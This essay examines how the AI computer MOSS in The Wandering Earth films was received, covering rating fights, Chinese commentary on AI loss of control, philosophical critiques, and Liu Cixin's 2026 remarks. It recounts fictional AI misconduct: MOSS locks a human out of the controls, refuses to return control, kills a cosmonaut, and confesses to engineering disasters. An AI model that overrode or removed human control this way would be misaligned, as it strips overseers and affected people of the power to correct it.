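Two weeks after the premiere, people were already using MOSS's complaint about human reason against the film's own audience. This was prompted by a fight over star ratings on Douban, a Chinese site where users review films and books. According to RADII, a wave of one-star ratings began on 10 February 2019, five days after the film opened. Some of these reviewers wrote that they had not watched the film, or that they just disliked Wu Jing, the actor who plays Liu Peiqiang. The film's defenders responded with many five-star ratings. Some serious film fans then added more one-star ratings because they wanted Douban to remain a review site and not become an ideological battleground. Finally, both camps blamed Douban's rating system and gave Douban's own app one star in the app stores.

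RADII's article ends with MOSS's line as a verdict on both camps. It is a good joke, since many of the five-star raters had presumably enjoyed watching Liu prove the computer wrong. It is less convincing as a diagnosis, because giving one star to a film one has not seen is quite a sensible way to protest, even if the rating is useless as a review. Despite the fight, the film averaged 7.9 out of 10 from more than 900,000 Douban reviews after two weeks in cinemas, according to China Film Insider's *‘The Wandering Earth’ Became the 2nd High-grossing Film of All Time*.

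The first machine in the film to become famous online was the voice in the giant trucks, rather than MOSS. The voice keeps reciting a rhyme about road safety. RADII found the rhyme on two navigation apps and on motorway signs around Chongqing, Suzhou and Shanghai, where millions of people were driving home for the New Year.

### A quarrel about nationalism

Chinese officials had publicly praised the film, which made a Douban rating look like a political statement, so the fight over ratings had little to do with AI. When reporters asked Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, why a Zhang Yimou film had dropped out of the Berlin festival, she suggested that they watch *The Wandering Earth*. CCP Watch (2019) recorded that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the film in its Zhong Sheng column on 14 February. RADII's writer thought that the official support drew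 nationalists into the cinemas and provoked the government's opponents.

A left-wing writer called Yuyan published a fuller account on the site Tootopia on 13 February, and the journal Chuang later translated it into English. Yuyan divides the film's most aggressive defenders into two groups. The "Little Pinks" are young nationalists who admire Wu Jing and blame foreign enemies for China's troubles. The "Industrial Party" are older and better educated, believe that technology drives progress, and look up to Liu Cixin. The film's critics had all sorts of complaints, about the storytelling, the portrayal of women or the lack of free speech in the film's world. Yuyan thinks the defenders' attacks pushed these critics into an alliance.

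Yuyan mentions MOSS only once, in a list of the plot's weaknesses, complaining that the film makes the computer stupid so that the hero can take it over. Yuyan also says that members of the Industrial Party want a small educated elite to rule and the masses to follow orders given in the name of science. MOSS's farewell broadcast gives such an order, and Earth survives because rescuers ignore it. If Yuyan is right about the Industrial Party, its members were cheering for a film whose plot contradicts their views, probably because they saw it as a triumph of Chinese engineering. But Yuyan opposes the Industrial Party and offers no figures on what either group believed.

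Academics also argued about China's place in the world. In Petrus Liu and Lisa Rofel's collection, Laura Trajber Waisbich connects the film with a view of China as both the cause of many global crises and the answer to them. Another contributor, Zeng, sees plain confidence in Chinese power.

### MOSS as a warning

One Chinese article used MOSS to raise the problem of control in a military setting. Its English title is *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*, and according to its subtitle, intelligent command and control systems "need early warning of rebellion". Officers use these networks to receive information and direct their forces, so a computer that runs a space station is a natural comparison.

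The word "rebellion" suits the prequel, where MOSS admits to a part in the disasters, better than it suits the first film. In the first film, MOSS could cite a law and a plan that the world's governments had approved, so an alarm designed to detect a machine breaking its orders might not have gone off. A more useful alarm would have gone off when MOSS cancelled Liu's permissions, whether or not it had orders to do so.

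Chinese terminology allows for this difference. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI. The glossary gives the term two senses. In the first, a system stops following its rules or doing what people want. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The station's crew lose control in the second sense as soon as MOSS locks Liu out. Whether they also lose it in the first sense depends on whose wishes count, the crew's or the government's.

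China's defence ministry used the same word on 11 March 2026, in a statement on military AI whose headline called for humans to stay in charge and prevent loss of control. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, was answering a question about American forces, so the statement was partly a criticism of a rival. He warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions about war and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He did not mention MOSS, but Makarov's death is an example of what he described, because an automatic system kills the cosmonaut without any human deciding that it should.

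### MOSS as a servant

People who defend MOSS usually have to blame someone else. For the first film, the obvious candidates are the officials who secretly approved the ark plan. *The Ignition of Species Being*, an essay on the prequel that draws on Karl Marx, defends MOSS differently, by holding humanity as a whole responsible.

"Species being" is Marx's term for people's recognition that they work for the sake of other people, not for a god or a ruler. In the essay's reading, MOSS is a benefactor because it does work that would otherwise take an enormous collective effort, such as building ten thousand engines. People hand this work to a computer, as they have turned to gods, because they want something above them all to settle the disagreements that might otherwise destroy them. They treat MOSS as a god, although it does not openly claim to be one.

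This is a good explanation of how MOSS came to have so much power. The governments in the films distrust one another, so a computer that belongs to none of them is an attractive referee. It is a weaker defence of MOSS, because in the essay's reading MOSS secretly starts the conflicts it is supposed to referee. Yuyan's remark about the stupid computer suggests a simpler defence for the first film, that MOSS loses the argument mainly because the plot requires a human hero to win it.

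### MOSS as a misleading fantasy

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that films like this teach the public the wrong things about AI. In *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (August 2022), Xu argued that a film needs vivid characters, but the workings of AI are mathematical and hard to show. No audience would sit through a five-minute explanation of a convolutional neural network, a type of program often used to recognise images. Film-makers therefore turn the machine into a character with a personality and values, and viewers assume that real AI is like the character.

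Xu lists three false beliefs that result: that AI normally looks like a person, that it can see a whole situation as a god would, and that it easily talks and sympathises with people. He never mentions MOSS or *The Wandering Earth*, and most of his examples are American. MOSS has no human body, so it does not contribute to the first belief, but it fits the second well.

Xu's main example of the god's-eye view is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which decides that some people must die for the good of humanity. Xu objects that a computer with great computing power still does not know everything. It can work out a missile's path only after people have given it a theory of how air behaves. A moral dilemma such as the trolley problem also requires an ethical theory, and people do not agree on one. Xu also disputes VIKI's calculation. As he reconstructs it, VIKI divides the world's resources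 by the number of people and finds that there is not enough for everyone. He objects that this ignores what people produce, the possibility that ageing populations will shrink, and the separate interests of the countries, communities and families to which people belong.

The same objections also work well against MOSS. Predicting Earth's collision with Jupiter, like predicting the missile's path, is a physics problem that MOSS could solve. Choosing the frozen eggs over the people on Earth is a moral choice, so MOSS must have got its answer from somewhere, most likely from the people who wrote the ark plan. MOSS also repeats VIKI's first mistake, because its forecast leaves out what the people on Earth might still do.

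Xu worries about the effects outside the cinema. He blames the same habits of mind for the excitement over Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017, and for exaggerated fear of "killer robots". In his view, people would still choose where an automatic weapon flies and what it may attack. He grants that such weapons might give some countries too great a military advantage, but he warns against exaggerating this worry, since many other weapons also widen the gap between strong and weak countries. He finds it hard to imagine any organisation wanting a weapons system entirely outside human control, though an organisation could end up with one without wanting it. His view conflicts with the call for early warning of rebellion. He has no survey of viewers to show that films caused these beliefs, and the news reports he describes might have had the same effect on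 people who never watch science fiction.

Other Chinese philosophers have been more worried. Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ding translated it in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* under a headline comparing Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence.

Even if Xu is right about most of the technology, a film can be wrong about how a computer works and still be right about what happens when people give one authority. MOSS's claim to have foreseen the whole rescue in 0.42 seconds is fantasy, but a much simpler machine could lock Liu out of the controls if its designers had allowed it to. Xu's own example of a good film supports this. He praises *Moneyball*, in which a baseball team uses statistics to choose players, for its fairly accurate picture of an algorithm's part in decisions.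 The film doesn't need to explain the algorithm in detail, because its drama comes from people deciding whether to trust the numbers.

One weakness of the reply is that *The Wandering Earth* shows very little of the people in authority. Yuyan complained that the United Earth Government is only a spooky, unseen voice. Viewers see one man fighting a machine and learn almost nothing about the officials who gave it its powers. If Xu is right that real conflicts over AI will set groups of people against each other, the film could mislead its audience about authority too.

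### Theories and a chatbot after the prequel

The prequel sold 4.043 billion yuan in tickets in 2023 and prompted viewers to search both films again for MOSS. Peliplat's *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II* accepts the confession MOSS makes during the credits and blames the 550 computers for every crisis. In the reviewer's translation, the computer tells humanity that the best way to continue its civilisation "is to destroy you".

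On a second viewing, the reviewer also noticed that the film is full of close-ups of surveillance cameras, and that it opens and closes with the same shot of the red dot in the middle of one. The shot puts the audience under observation along with the characters. This is good evidence that Gwo wanted viewers to feel MOSS's presence from the start. But a computer can watch a disaster without having arranged it, so the only evidence for the part of the theory that says MOSS caused events is the confession.

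Newspapers asked scientists how much of the technology in *The Wandering Earth 2* could be real. On 29 January 2023, 海峡都市报 quoted Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, in *《流浪地球2》中的“硬科技”*. The article's discussion of AI starts from Benben, the film's robot dog. Chen said that some robots could already learn, perceive and make decisions, but that AI could not yet take part in daily life as fully as a person does. He left open whether AI should ever work the way human intelligence does.

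A few weeks later, in February 2023, a team at Fudan University led by the computer scientist Qiu Xipeng opened a chatbot named MOSS, after the computer in the films, to public testing. It answered questions and wrote text. This was awkward for Xu, who works at the same university and had written six months earlier that a chatbot prepared to talk about the weather could not be expected to discuss philosophy. The third belief he had called false, that machines talk easily with people, was quickly becoming true, at least as far as conversation went. His doubts about machine sympathy, and his argument that a computer needs someone's ethical theory before it can make a moral choice, do not depend on how well the computer talks.

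### Liu Cixin and the third film in 2026

Liu Cixin's original story had no ruling computer, but by 2026 he was describing how one might arise. On 28 March he took part in a discussion with the investor Mi Lei, the software entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi and the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan, published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi and colleagues, 2026). Liu Cixin said people would first give AI repetitive and unimportant work, then more important powers and decisions, until it ran much or most of society. He called this a road of no return. If people asked for their power back, he said, the AI might well return it, but by then people might not want it or be able to do the work themselves.

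In the film, MOSS refuses to give up control, but Liu Peiqiang still knows how to fly the station without it. Liu Cixin describes a different danger, in which people could override the computer but nobody would know what to do next.

Zhou drew on his own work, where he had been supervising several AI programmers and could not keep up with reading their code. He expected people to hand over the writing of software first, then its checking and maintenance, and finally to lose the ability to write it. Zhang was more hopeful and thought people would solve such problems once they recognised them. But he also asked where future experts would come from if beginners no longer did the basic work, a question that rather supports Liu Cixin's view.

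Mi then asked how AI would change the *Three-Body* trilogy, and Liu Cixin answered that *The Wandering Earth* was the better case. When he wrote it, he gave humanity two choices, fleeing in ships or moving the planet. Today, he said, he would add a more obvious one, uploading people into computers. All of humanity could then fit inside a small machine and survive almost anywhere. The prequel had already explored something like this through Tu Hengyu and his daughter. The strongest objection to MOSS's plan is that it leaves the living behind. Uploading would avoid that objection, provided that an uploaded copy is still the same person.

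Liu Cixin gave an interview to the *People's Daily* in October at the Galaxy Awards, a Chinese science fiction prize (Chen, 2026, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*). He said that human intelligence and strength have limits, that evolution prepared people for Earth and not for the universe, and that AI might carry on Earth's civilisation. "That future may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful," he said.

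On this view, even an ark that lost all its frozen eggs on the way would be worth something if MOSS and the archive arrived. This makes the decision to leave easier to defend than MOSS's own argument did, since MOSS presented the ark as a way to start humanity again. But Liu Cixin was not recommending that people give up. He still wanted people, not only probes, to travel to Mars and the moons of Jupiter, and he said that if AI leapt ahead while humans stayed as they are, it would become an alien and survival would be the first question.

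His views on how people might keep up with AI seem to have shifted during the year. In March he suspected that merging with machines was only a comforting idea, because a small human part would add little to a far greater intelligence. In October he thought AI might develop alongside such a merger, and said that if people could not beat it, they could join it.

On 29 June 2026 the film programme 中国电影报道 reported, in *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展*, that the third film's script adviser, Wang Hongwei, and his colleagues were also following AI closely. According to the report, AI's progress was shaping the writing, the production methods and the film's treatment of AI's future. Gwo gave a broader explanation for the constant revisions, writing of a "desperate pride" at the speed of Chinese technology. The examples in Jiang's August report are a rocket recovered at sea, nuclear fusion and a plan to deflect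 an asteroid.

The columnist Zhang Shule wrote in TMTPost's *万万没想到！中国科幻，122岁啦* on 2 October 2026 that the film would open at the Spring Festival of 2027, which falls on 6 February. Zhang cites no announcement, and Jiang's August report gives no release date. The script was still changing in August, so a February opening would leave Gwo very little time.
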